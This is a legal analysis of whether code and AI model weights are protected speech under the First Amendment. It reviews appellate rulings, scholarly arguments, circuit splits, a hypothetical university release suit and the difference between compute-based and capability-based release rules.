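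Sack recognized that this reasoning might extend to officers' orders to soldiers, doctors' instructions to patients and diners' requests to waiters. He did not want courts to treat all of those as something other than speech, so he called for careful analysis of each case. He also accepted that some customers had used Recurrence only as a source of information, and that its messages to them might well be protected. AVCO still had to register for selling the automatic system, but Sack told the trial judge to narrow an injunction that would have stopped the company from publishing the program as commentary on the markets. Only one colleague joined this part of the opinion. The third judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have avoided the constitutional question.

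Relying on marketing kept the *Vartuli* ruling narrow, but it also means that identical software can be speech or not depending on how it is marketed. Newman's rule in *Corley* about code addressed to a computer draws on *Vartuli* but does not depend on marketing.

### Volokh's exceptions

*Crime-Facilitating Speech* (Volokh, 2004) argued that these disputes belong to a much larger group involving speech that makes crimes or other wrongs easier, such as describing gaps in a security system, selling term papers or publishing the names of abortion providers. It found that the Supreme Court had never squarely considered whether the First Amendment should have an exception for such speech. The Court came close in 2010, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, when it upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups but stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups.

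Volokh would protect most speech of this kind, with three exceptions. The first, as summarised in Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading*, covers someone who speaks to a few people knowing they are likely to use the information to commit a crime or escape punishment. The second covers facts with very few lawful uses. The third covers information that could help someone cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

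The first exception resembles the part of section 842(p) about a known recipient, and the second resembles Canby's treatment of SOAP. None of the exceptions depends on the speaker's purpose, although purpose was central in *Rice*. Volokh (2019) lists crime-facilitating speech among the areas in which lower courts do use purpose tests, but is sceptical of such tests in general. Jurors have to guess at motives, and their dislike of a speaker's opinions may distort the guess. Two publishers with different motives can do the same damage with the same words. But if purpose were ignored, a court would have to treat Paladin like a newspaper that reprinted the manual to report on the trial, unless it could find some other difference between them.

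The Supreme Court has since made it easier for prosecutors to avoid *Brandenburg*. In 1949 it recognised an exception for speech integral to a crime, then largely neglected it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* explains that the Court did not cite the 1949 case between 1991 and 2005, but has revived the exception since 2006 without defining it well. An essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that prosecutors should not be able to escape the First Amendment by charging a speaker with solicitation instead of incitement, and that every crime consisting of speech should require a serious social harm. Under that approach, *Rice* and *Mendelsohn* would be more secure if the courts had relied on the harm as well as the label. The three murders in *Rice* would easily meet the requirement, but sending bookkeeping software to a policeman, as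 in *Mendelsohn*, might not.

### A general-purpose open model

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model for writing, programming and research. Millions of people use it lawfully, but a few thousand use it to write malware or phishing emails. The developer expected some misuse but did not want it.

*Rice* would not help a prosecutor much here. The developer is closer to the film-maker whose work inspires a copycat than to Paladin. Luttig's decision rested on Paladin's conceded purpose, and he raised the possibility that merely foreseeing misuse might not be enough for liability. He did not say that a publisher who only foresees misuse is always safe, so a plaintiff could still argue for liability in a particular case. Section 842(p) also requires more than general foresight, and releasing weights to everyone differs from giving them to a person whose plans the developer knows. If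 a user wrote to the company about a planned bombing and an employee replied with advice, the employee might commit a crime, but releasing the model would still not be one.

The model is also not much like SOAP, whose customers were mostly criminals and whose features suited their business. A general-purpose model is closer to the pencils and coffeemakers in Mendelsohn's argument, although it can do far more damage than either. If someone later fine-tunes it into a specialised criminal tool, Canby's reasoning suggests that person would be responsible.

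*Vartuli* is harder to set aside. A computer runs the weights without anyone reading them, much as an automated version of Recurrence would trade by itself. Whether that takes the weights outside the First Amendment is a separate question from whether their developer has assisted a crime. Most users read the model's answers and decide what to do, like the customers who treated Recurrence as information. People who let a model send emails or run programs without checking each step are closer to the traders Sack described, who obeyed Recurrence's instructions. Yet even a court that fully accepted Sack's reasoning would conclude only that the government may regulate the system as it regulates other products, and the government would still need a law that forbids the release.

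Volokh's third exception goes further than any of these rulings. It could cover a general-purpose model that gave real help in making a biological weapon, even if the developer meant well and almost everyone used the model for something else. The exception is a scholar's proposal, and the three cases did not raise it. A government worried about such a model would do better to defend its law under the *O'Brien* test, as a rule about what the model can do, than to accuse the developer of aiding criminals.

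### A model sold for fraud

Now suppose someone takes the same model, fine-tunes it on successful phishing emails and removes its safeguards. He advertises it on a criminal forum as a way to empty strangers' bank accounts, charges a monthly fee, and helps subscribers get past spam filters.

He has made no concession like Paladin's, but a jury could infer his purpose from the advertisements, as Luttig thought a jury could infer Paladin's from its promotional description. The time between a sale and a fraud would not protect him, because he is supplying a method and has no need to persuade anyone. Prosecutors would still have to prove the elements of a crime, which for aiding and abetting generally means showing that somebody committed the fraud. Section 842(p) would not help them, because it concerns explosives and other weapons, and violent crimes.

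The comparison with SOAP is even closer. Both sellers know what most of their customers do, both offer support, and the help with spam filters corresponds to the quick erase function. The seller might point out that security companies send fake phishing emails to test their clients' staff. That would be a good defense if he sold mainly to such companies, but if they were a handful among hundreds of criminals, Canby's treatment of the large bettors suggests that it would fail.

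A model that writes malware raises similar issues. The Third Circuit has noted that laws against distributing viruses are not automatically unconstitutional. But a model is further removed from the damage than a finished virus, because a customer still has to ask for the virus and release it. That distance would matter less if the seller had designed the model to do little besides write malware and had shown customers how to use it.

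*Vartuli* is of limited use in fraud cases. Malware runs on a victim's computer whether or not the victim understands it, but a phishing email works only if the victim reads it and judges it to be true. The government can punish that deception without *Vartuli*, because the First Amendment does not protect lies told to get someone's money.

The seller's position is therefore weak, but the weights might remain available after his business closes. Suppose a university laboratory copies them into a public archive so that researchers can train better spam filters. The laboratory has no criminal purpose, so *Rice* would be of little help to a prosecutor. *Mendelsohn* would help somewhat more, since the model is still narrowly designed for fraud, but the laboratory could answer that it had found a lawful use and was offering the model to the people who need it.

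## Which of these rulings bind a court today?

*Bernstein* is probably the best-known authority for the idea that code is speech, but no court has to follow it. Few of the other code cases bind any given judge, and people often cite those that do for more than they decided.

| Ruling | Court and year | Stage | What the court decided | Status in early December 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
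| *United States v. Mendelsohn* | Ninth Circuit, 1990 | Appeal from convictions | Sellers of a bookmaking program had no free speech defence | In force | Federal trial courts in the western states |
| *Rice v. Paladin* | Fourth Circuit, 1997 | Appeal before any trial | The First Amendment did not bar a lawsuit against a publisher that conceded it meant to help murderers | In force | Federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas |
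| *Bernstein* | Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Appeal from a ruling for Bernstein | The licensing system for encryption was an unlawful prior restraint | Withdrawn in September 1999 | Nobody |
| *Junger v. Daley* | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Appeal from a ruling for the government | The First Amendment covers source code | In force | Federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee |
| *Vartuli* | Second Circuit, 2000 | Appeal after trial | A trading program sold for automatic use was not protected speech | In force | Federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
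| *Corley* | Second Circuit, 2001 | Appeal after trial | Object code can be speech, but the ban on posting DeCSS passed intermediate scrutiny | In force | The same courts as *Vartuli* |
| *Defense Distributed v. State Department* | Fifth Circuit, 2016 | Request for a preliminary injunction | Publishing gun files risked more harm than delay did | In force | Federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi |
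| *Green* (first appeal) | D.C. Circuit, 2022 | Request for a preliminary injunction | The DMCA is content-neutral, and Huang was unlikely to win | In force | The federal trial court in Washington |
| *Green* (second appeal) | D.C. Circuit, 2024 | Appeal from a dismissal | The DMCA survives a facial challenge | In force | The federal trial court in Washington |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* | Third Circuit, 2026 | Appeal from a dismissal | A publisher must show that its code is used expressively, and this complaint did not | In force, with a Supreme Court petition pending | Federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware |

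Later panels of the same appeals court must normally follow these rulings too, until the full court or the Supreme Court changes the law.

### How little some of them decided

Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein* when the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case. When the court agreed to rehear an unrelated case, *United States of America v. Viken Hovsepian*, Chief Judge Schroeder (2003) barred anyone from citing that panel's opinion as precedent to the Ninth Circuit or its trial courts, except for any part the larger panel adopted. In *Bernstein*, the larger panel never sat, so it adopted nothing. Krause could still draw on the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning in the Third Circuit's 2026 opinion, but only because she found it persuasive.

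*Junger* is still binding in the Sixth Circuit, so a federal trial judge in Cleveland must accept that the First Amendment covers source code and apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on it. But the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules were valid, so it gave no example of how a restriction on code passes or fails that test.

The Fifth Circuit's 2016 ruling binds trial judges in Texas when they weigh the harms of an injunction, so a government trying to keep weights offline during a lawsuit would cite it. The ruling does not help a judge decide whether code is speech. The full court voted nine to five against rehearing the case, according to Blackman, but a refusal to rehear is not approval of the panel's reasoning.

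The Third Circuit's rule that a publisher must show that the First Amendment covers its code binds trial judges in New Jersey. But because the court ruled on the pleadings, those judges still have no guidance from it on what level of scrutiny to apply if a publisher makes that showing.

### Does anything belong beside *Corley*?

*Corley* is the main appellate ruling on a restriction on publishing code that decided First Amendment coverage, applied a level of scrutiny and reached a final judgment. *Green* comes closest to doing the same. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered Huang's code, but only to assess whether he was likely to win, and the facial challenge was not properly before the court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The trial court granted a motion for final judgment in May 2023, according to a brief that the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) filed in the second appeal. The 2024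 ruling was therefore final, but it no longer concerned Huang's code. The judges upheld the ban on circumvention and the system under which the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from it, according to Mondaq.

*Green* is therefore a weaker guide than *Corley* to how much evidence a government needs to justify stopping one person from publishing one program.

*Mendelsohn* and *Vartuli* both followed trials, but neither court applied intermediate scrutiny, because each denied the software First Amendment protection at an earlier step.

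A state ruling, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), is more likely to bind a court today. It concerned an order under trade secret law that barred posting DeCSS. The California Supreme Court treated the program as speech but found the order content-neutral. It held that the First Amendment allowed the order, assuming that DeCSS revealed a trade secret. A lower court threw the order out the next year because the information was no longer secret, but *Bunner* still supports *Corley* on the level of First Amendment scrutiny.

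### Where a dispute over weights would land

Bernstein, Karn and Junger challenged the same federal encryption controls in California, Washington, D.C., and Ohio, and each got a different answer. A company suing a federal agency can usually file either in the district where it has its main office or in Washington, D.C., and Congress sends challenges to some agency rules straight to the D.C. Circuit. A challenge to a state's law usually goes to a federal court in that state.

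Many of the large AI developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A San Francisco judge could read *Bernstein* for ideas, but the software ruling she would have to follow is *Mendelsohn*, which went against the sellers of the software. She would also have to follow *United States v. Barnett*, the Ninth Circuit's 1982 decision on drug-making instructions. Neither would control a case about a general-purpose model, because both depended on close ties to crime. She would have to decide for herself whether the First Amendment covers weights. Although the Ninth Circuit is the court most associated with the idea that code is speech, it has no binding ruling to that effect for her to follow, while a judge in Ohio does have one.

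A challenge to New York's safety law for advanced models would probably go to a federal judge in the Second Circuit, where the law on code is most developed. Precedent there would help a developer show that the First Amendment applies, because the judge would have to accept that even object code can be speech. *Vartuli* would also bind her, so New York could argue that some uses of a model fall outside the First Amendment. The developer would have poor prospects under First Amendment scrutiny, because the judge would have to treat a law aimed at a program's functional capability as content-neutral and expect the developer to produce evidence that any narrower restriction it proposes would work.

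None of the rulings in the table binds a federal judge in Chicago, who would hear a challenge to the Illinois law. She would apply Supreme Court cases such as *Reed* and *City of Austin*, and the Seventh Circuit's general free speech rulings. In *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Seventh Circuit held that the First Amendment covers making an audio recording as well as publishing one. A developer could cite that ruling to argue that the steps leading to publication are protected too. On code itself, she could choose among the other circuits' approaches, as the Orlando judge in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* did in February 2026 when he chose the Third Circuit's five factors.

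A judge in Washington reviewing a federal rule on weights would start from *Green*. If the rule applied to models because of what they can do, she would have strong reason to call it content-neutral. She would have more freedom to decide whether the First Amendment covers weights at all, because the government conceded coverage in *Green* and the D.C. Circuit left the question open. That concession would not normally stop the government from arguing that weights, a different kind of file, are not covered. Richey's deference to the President in Karn's case would not bind her, because he was a trial judge.

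These expectations hold only if the case stays in federal court. A state can sue to enforce its own law in its own courts, as California did against CTRLPew. State judges must follow the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment, but most states treat federal appeals court rulings as persuasive only. A New York state judge could therefore decline to follow *Corley*. A state trial judge in California would have to follow *Bunner*, but a federal judge there would not.

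A developer might also try to sue another state's officials in its home courts. Defense Distributed sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas, and the Fifth Circuit allowed it in 2020 because he had aimed his enforcement at the company there. If other circuits agreed, a San Francisco developer threatened similarly by New York's attorney general might be able to sue at home and avoid *Corley*. The plan would fail if a judge transferred the case, as happened to Defense Distributed.

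### The disputed circuit split

A circuit split, in which federal appeals courts answer the same legal question differently, is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case. In its petition, Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit created a direct and acknowledged split with *Junger* over when a court should consider what code does.

The rulings conflict on source code. Suppose a programmer posts the source code for a thermostat, with no explanation, and a state bans the code because hackers could use it to overload the power grid. In Ohio, the state would have to justify the ban under intermediate scrutiny. In New Jersey, the programmer would first have to show that posting the code communicates ideas, and might lose before the state produced any evidence about the grid.

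Defense Distributed's claim that the conflict decided its own case is less certain. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit protected source code as a way to exchange "information and ideas about computer programming". A design file for a pistol conveys ideas about a pistol, and Krause doubted that such files fit the categories of source code and object code. A judge in Ohio might extend *Junger* to gun files, but she could also limit it to source code and dismiss the same complaint without contradicting the Sixth Circuit.

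The company's word "acknowledged" is partly right. Krause openly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning, but she also wrote that the Third Circuit was joining its "sister circuits in holding that computer code can be covered". No appeals court disputes that code can be covered, but there is disagreement over whether a court may presume coverage for a whole category of code.

The petition also claims that the Third Circuit is the first appeals court in 25 years to depart from a broad consensus, which it says includes *Corley* and *Green*. This is the weakest part of the argument. The petition admits that the government had conceded coverage in *Green*. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit had undisputed evidence that programmers read object code. Krause might well have found coverage on the same evidence, since her test depends on who is communicating with whom. In *Vartuli*, long before 2026, the Second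 Circuit had also examined how customers used the software, although Defense Distributed could fairly answer that the case concerned signals to traders rather than code that people read.

The narrower reading is more convincing. The Sixth and Third Circuits disagree about whether to presume that source code is speech, and the other circuits either have not decided the question or have rulings that fit both approaches. The Supreme Court often waits for more courts to take sides before resolving a disagreement between two. New Jersey has asked it not to take the case.

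If the Court refuses the case, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding in three states, and courts elsewhere may choose whether to follow it. If the Court takes the question about code, on which it has never ruled, its answer will bind every state and federal court. Even a complete win for Defense Distributed on that question would settle only whether the First Amendment covers code, because the company asks the justices to leave the remaining First Amendment issues to the lower courts. *Corley* would still be the fullest appellate example for a judge who then had to decide how closely to examine a restriction on code.

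## Are model weights speech?

No American court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights, and existing rulings don't clearly answer the question. *Junger* was about source code, and the court in *Corley* relied on evidence that programmers read object code. Scholars who debate coverage also disagree about whether weights are instructions for a machine or data derived from human writing through training.

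### Numbers for a machine

Rozenshtein argues that the way people use model weights puts them outside the First Amendment. In his view, code counts as speech when people exchange it much as they exchange prose or mathematical notation. He accepts that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but he places weights comfortably on the non-speech side. People distribute weights mainly so that a computer can run the model, and engineers could not use billions of numbers to discuss ideas with each other.

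He and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, later added the argument that no human writes model weights. Paradis (2024) quotes this point but disagrees with them in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Bernstein chose every line of Snuffle, whereas engineers who train a model choose the text and the method, and a computer then calculates the weights without anyone at the company having a view on what each one should be.

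Rozenshtein concedes two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. The First Amendment would also cover publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation. The protester could still lose under the *O'Brien* test, as O'Brien did after burning his draft card, if the government's reason for the restriction had nothing to do with the protest.

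In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion while defending a system of government approval for AI models. They expect the First Amendment to cover training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them, whereas nobody discusses weights number by number. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture is expressive but whose lift shafts and fire exits are not. They admit that a critic would object that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the two are hard to separate. They reply that building the model is still not an expressive activity, but this mostly doesn't answer the objection about the model's function.

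*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that the First Amendment should not protect weights. It argues that distributing weights is conduct, because they are predominantly functional and people do not use them as a medium of communication. It accepts that listeners may have rights in a model's outputs, but distinguishes those outputs from the components that produce them. It also cites security research that treats weights as valuable assets at risk of theft, but this adds little to the constitutional argument, because an unpublished novel can also be valuable and worth stealing.

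### Data made from speech

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a 2024 comment warning that export controls on weights might hinder scientific dialogue. In a separate filing on the constitutional argument, CDT (2024) concedes that weights are not code and that people cannot comprehend them directly. It also concedes that this may matter, because earlier courts stressed that some specialists could read the programs at issue. It nevertheless calls weights "arguably more expressive" than encryption software. Weights reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human language or imagery, and a person who runs them can obtain stories, explanations and pictures, whereas Snuffle could only scramble and unscramble messages.

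In its filing, CDT overstates how favourable the precedents are. It says the Sixth Circuit found in *Junger* that the government had not justified its controls, but the court sent that question back to the trial judge.

Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, goes further and argues that laws aimed at large language models should face strict scrutiny. He divides an AI system into inputs, outputs, algorithms and weights. Algorithms are instructions, and courts usually apply the *O'Brien* test to limits on distributing instructions. Weights are the data the algorithms operate on, and in a language model they represent a body of human speech. He sees no reason why encoding speech as numbers should remove its protection.

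In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that compiling and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis thinks the same reasoning protects a developer who selects training text. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese officials audit the training data and answers of models developed in China, which he takes as evidence that models carry ideas. He limits the argument to language models, and assumes that models of protein folding or the game of Go get only whatever protection scientific data receive.

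His position is nearly the opposite of Mark and Scher's. They would protect the algorithms but not the weights, whereas he would usually give the weights more protection than the algorithms. Under his approach, a ban on a file of weights, which nobody can read, would usually face a stricter test than a ban on readable Python code.

The argument from selection works best for a model built to express a point of view. Social media users see the posts that the company chose, but someone who downloads weights doesn't receive the training data, and its slant may show only in some answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The resulting weights partly reflect what worked on tasks such as programming exercises, which has less to do with anyone's editorial judgement.

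Even a court that accepted these arguments for First Amendment coverage would not have to apply strict scrutiny. Judge Richey reasoned in *Karn* that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for the rule, and *Corley* supports this approach. If a law restricts weights because the model can write malware, calling the weights pure speech does not make the law content-based.

### Five comparisons

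Source code is the least helpful comparison for a developer arguing that weights are speech, because programmers write source code partly for one another to read, and weights are not written for people to read. Training code is source code, but a ban on publishing the weights would still let the developer publish the training code.

Object code is a closer analogy to model weights, and the law on it is better for developers than opponents of First Amendment coverage suggest. *Corley* held that object code can be speech, although Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided treating its transmission as protected expression. The Third Circuit notes that the Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein* expressed no opinion on object code because they had no evidence about its expressive uses, contrary to Mark and Scher's claim that the court denied it protection.

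*Corley* still helps only a developer who can produce similar evidence about weights. A programmer can use a disassembler to turn object code into a list of instructions, each of which is explained in the chip's manual. An individual weight has no such explanation, and it has an effect only in combination with many others. Engineers often exchange weights, but mostly to run them or train them further.

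Scientific data make a stronger comparison, as a toy language model shows. This program counts which words follow which in a short text:

```python
from collections import Counter

text = "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept".split()
follows = Counter(zip(text, text[1:]))

print(follows["the", "cat"], follows["the", "mat"])
```

The program prints "2 1" because "cat" follows "the" twice in the text and "mat" follows it once. A second program could use these counts to write sentences, choosing "cat" after "the" twice as often as "mat". So the counts both describe the text and determine what a computer does. Training a real model does not produce a table of counts that anyone can look up, but its weights have the same two roles.

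Rozenshtein considers this comparison and points out that the raw output of a seismograph is just as hard to read. He answers that people use weights mainly to operate a machine, not to describe reality. That is true of most downloads, but the argument depends on how people use the file, and some people do study it. The distinction between data and instructions, on which Paradis relies, also depends on use. Defense Distributed called its gun files "mere information stores", but its complaint still failed.

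A compressed library would clearly be speech. Nobody can read a zip file of novels without software, yet a ban on distributing the file would be a ban on distributing the novels. Paradis makes this point about the marks on a CD-ROM, and it shows that a file can be speech even if people cannot read it unaided. But users cannot recover the full training text from a model's weights as they can recover novels from a zip file, although models do memorise some passages. Meta trained the smallest of its original Llama 3 models, which has 8 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, far too many for the weights to preserve all the text. Paradis admits that language models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, but he doubts that this difference matters under current law.

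The opposite comparison is to a machine part. Judge Krause wrote that there is nothing inherently expressive about building a car engine, and that purely functional code may be no different. This comparison is also incomplete, as player piano rolls show. In 1908, a year before Congress gave composers rights over mechanical reproductions, the Supreme Court described the perforated paper rolls as parts of a machine and held that they were not copies of the sheet music, partly because people could not read them. But a ban on rolls of protest songs would still raise a free speech problem.

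A piano roll plays one tune that somebody composed, whereas the same weights can produce a sonnet or a computer virus, depending on the prompt. None of the five comparisons fits well enough to settle whether weights are speech for every release. The comparison with scientific data comes closest, but it supports a developer's case only when people use the weights as evidence or as an object of study.

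### Can researchers now read weights?

Rozenshtein's claim that people can't read weights makes an exception for running a model or analysing it by computer, so it is more careful than the slogan that nobody can read them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, do both. In a 2024 passage that Paradis quotes, Rozenshtein and his co-authors noted that leading experts had needed months to begin to understand one medium-sized model.

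Researchers have since made progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity inside the model that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it worked by observing the model as it ran.

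An OpenAI team came closer to reading the weights themselves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small models that the team trained with nearly all the weights set to zero. So few connections remained that the researchers could trace how a model picked the matching quotation mark to close a piece of text in Python. These models were far less capable than commercial ones. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that researchers largely do not understand how models work inside.

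This research makes it harder to claim that people could never extract information from weights, but it does not show that anyone uses weights to send a message. Kerr's padlock is relevant again, because a locksmith with good tools can learn a great deal from a lock even though its maker never meant to communicate it. The Anthropic paper's title compares the work to biology, and biologists also learn from cells that nobody made to convey a message.

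The research matters more because it gives people a new reason to exchange weights. If one laboratory claims to have found where a model stores a fact, another laboratory needs the weights to check. The first laboratory then publishes them as evidence, much as a geologist publishes seismograph readings. Publishing weights for this purpose supports the argument that the First Amendment covers them, even if nobody can read most of the file. The argument would not help a company much if it releases a model only so that customers can run it.

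### Do users have a right to the weights?

Another argument for coverage applies even if weights are not speech. If people have a First Amendment right to use a model's answers, a government might violate that right by keeping the weights from them.

Courts have barely considered the first part of this argument. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the lawsuit on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the public has a right to receive information from AI whether or not a human speaker produced it. Conway refused. She allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect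 Generative AI Outputs?*). The parties later settled, so the case never resolved the question, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) disputes Conway's reasoning. Conway had looked for a human "expressive choice" behind the chatbot's words, an idea she took from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barthold replies that developers make many such choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to say. When Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures in 2024, people blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the results.

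Barthold puts more weight on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction because holding him responsible for every book in his shop would have narrowed what the public could read. Barthold reasons that restrictions on an AI company similarly burden the people who want its model's answers. He acknowledges that the Court has sometimes treated the right to hear as an extension of someone else's right to speak. Under that view, a text with no human speaker would be harder to protect.

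Other scholars also put people's rights ahead of the machine's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* introduces an article by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They are inclined to protect outputs and think users' rights probably matter more than developers'. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* says restrictions on AI may raise serious problems when they affect human speakers or listeners. Salib (2024) rejects protection for outputs in *AI outputs are not protected speech* and fears that it would obstruct safety laws.

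Even if a model's outputs are speech, extending the right to its weights requires a further argument, which Rozenshtein partly supplies. He does not regard a video game's object code as speech, but he says the government could not ban the game's sale, because people need the code to play it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Minneapolis Star* (1983), when it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A government cannot always avoid the First Amendment by restricting the materials of speech. But the Court objected to a tax that singled out the press, and newspapers still had to pay ordinary taxes. A law that restricts any software able to carry out a cyberattack would therefore be easier to defend than one that targets language models because of the content of their outputs.

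Rozenshtein's main reply is that most users don't need the weights, because a ban on releasing them would not affect hosted access to models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. This is a good answer for someone who wants help with a letter, but a weaker one for a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside company, or a crime novelist whose scenes a hosted model refuses to write. CDT worries that if only closed models were available, a few companies would decide what knowledge and expression people could get from AI. Hosted access can also disappear, as it did for users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. If they had had the weights on their own machines, they could have kept using the models.

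A court would probably ask how much a ban takes from users such as the novelist or the hospital, since *Corley* recognised no right of fair users to the most convenient method of copying. They would lose little from a ban on one dangerous model if hundreds of other open-weight models remained lawful, but they would have a much better claim against a ban on all capable open-weight models. Neither could rely on a right to receive information to defend an automated system that attacks computer networks without conveying information to anyone.

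### A university lab's model

A hypothetical case shows how the Third Circuit's test would apply to model weights. A laboratory at a New Jersey university has trained a language model with 8 billion weights to study how models store facts, and wants to publish the weights with a paper and the training code. The paper claims that a small group of weights stores the model's facts about geography, and that readers can check this by setting those weights to zero. In this example, New Jersey has made it a crime to publish the weights of any model that can write working malware, which this model can do. The laboratory sues before publishing.

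The paper is plainly speech, and the laboratory could easily show that its training code communicates ideas to other programmers. But the law forbids neither, and the Third Circuit looks at the particular use that a law burdens, so the laboratory has to show that publishing the weights is expressive. It might argue that weights are data, so a test for code does not apply to them. That would help little, because Krause also refused to treat all information as speech.

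The weights are not source code, and people cannot read them directly, which counts against the laboratory. But Krause mentioned source code and object code only as examples, so the laboratory should explain the weights' file format and the tools researchers use to examine them.

Its best evidence is how other researchers will use the weights. They will open the file, change the weights the paper identifies, and test whether the model still places Paris in France. The state will answer that anyone else can load the same file and use it as an ordinary chatbot.

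Asked who is communicating with whom, the laboratory will say that it is addressing other scientists. But those scientists also send instructions to a computer each time they run the model, and the download page is open to everyone. The Third Circuit gave no guidance on such mixed audiences, but a history of exchanging weights with particular research groups would help the laboratory show that it has a real scientific audience.

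The purpose of the release should count in the laboratory's favour, especially if its grant application promised to let others check the results. Plans for a company to sell services built on the model would weaken that evidence but not necessarily defeat it, since the test seems to allow mixed purposes.

The remaining factor, what the weights communicate, is the hardest. The state will argue that the paper contains all the ideas and that the weights convey information only about themselves. The laboratory can answer that the weights are its evidence, because readers with only the paper and the code could not examine the same model. Retraining would be expensive and would probably produce different weights, since training involves random choices and small variations between machines.

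The laboratory would need a much more specific complaint than Defense Distributed's:

| Too general | Specific enough for a court to assess |
|---|---|
| The release contains AI model files. | It contains a paper, Python training code and a 16-gigabyte file of weights. The law forbids publishing only the weights, because the model can write working malware. |
| The weights have scientific value. | The paper identifies 4,000 weights that store facts about geography, and readers can test this by setting them to zero. |
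| Researchers will use the weights. | Two named research groups have asked for the file and described the experiments they will run on it. |
| The weights express ideas. | The weights let readers check the paper's central claim, which the text and the training code do not allow by themselves. |

The allegation in the top row may embarrass the university, which has to say publicly that its model can write malware. But a complaint without it would repeat one of Defense Distributed's mistakes by not showing that the law applies to the file.

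With these allegations, the laboratory would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, but the state could dispute the facts later. The state might produce download records showing that almost everyone used the model to write emails, or argue that the laboratory could have sent the weights privately to the two research groups. If the laboratory established First Amendment coverage, the state could still try to justify the law by pointing to what the model can do.

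A company that released the same file as a free chatbot, without a paper or an experiment, could make few of these allegations. It would have to rely on its choice of training text, as Paradis proposes, or on its users' right to receive the model's answers. The Third Circuit has not considered either argument.

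## Does it matter whether a release rule turns on compute or on dangerous capability?

The choice matters because, if a court accepts that the First Amendment covers model weights, it could affect how closely the court examines the law. A law against releasing models trained with more than a set amount of compute would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, but training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A law against releasing models with dangerous capabilities would fit the danger better. If that danger lies in what a model tells people, though, the law comes close to regulating content, and a court might apply strict scrutiny.

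Two imaginary federal laws show the difference:

- The compute rule forbids anyone to release the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the model has adequate safeguards.
- The capability rule forbids anyone to release the weights of a model that can give serious help with a biological attack or a cyberattack.

### Counting operations

The compute rule uses a compute threshold, a legal trigger that depends on how many arithmetic operations went into training. Engineers usually estimate that number with a short formula:

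operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

When a model predicts a token, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the weights during training takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per weight for each token.

In July 2024, Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that size.

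Many newer models use only some of their weights at a time. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released a year before Kimi K3, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The estimate leaves out the weights that are not used for that token.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
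| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |

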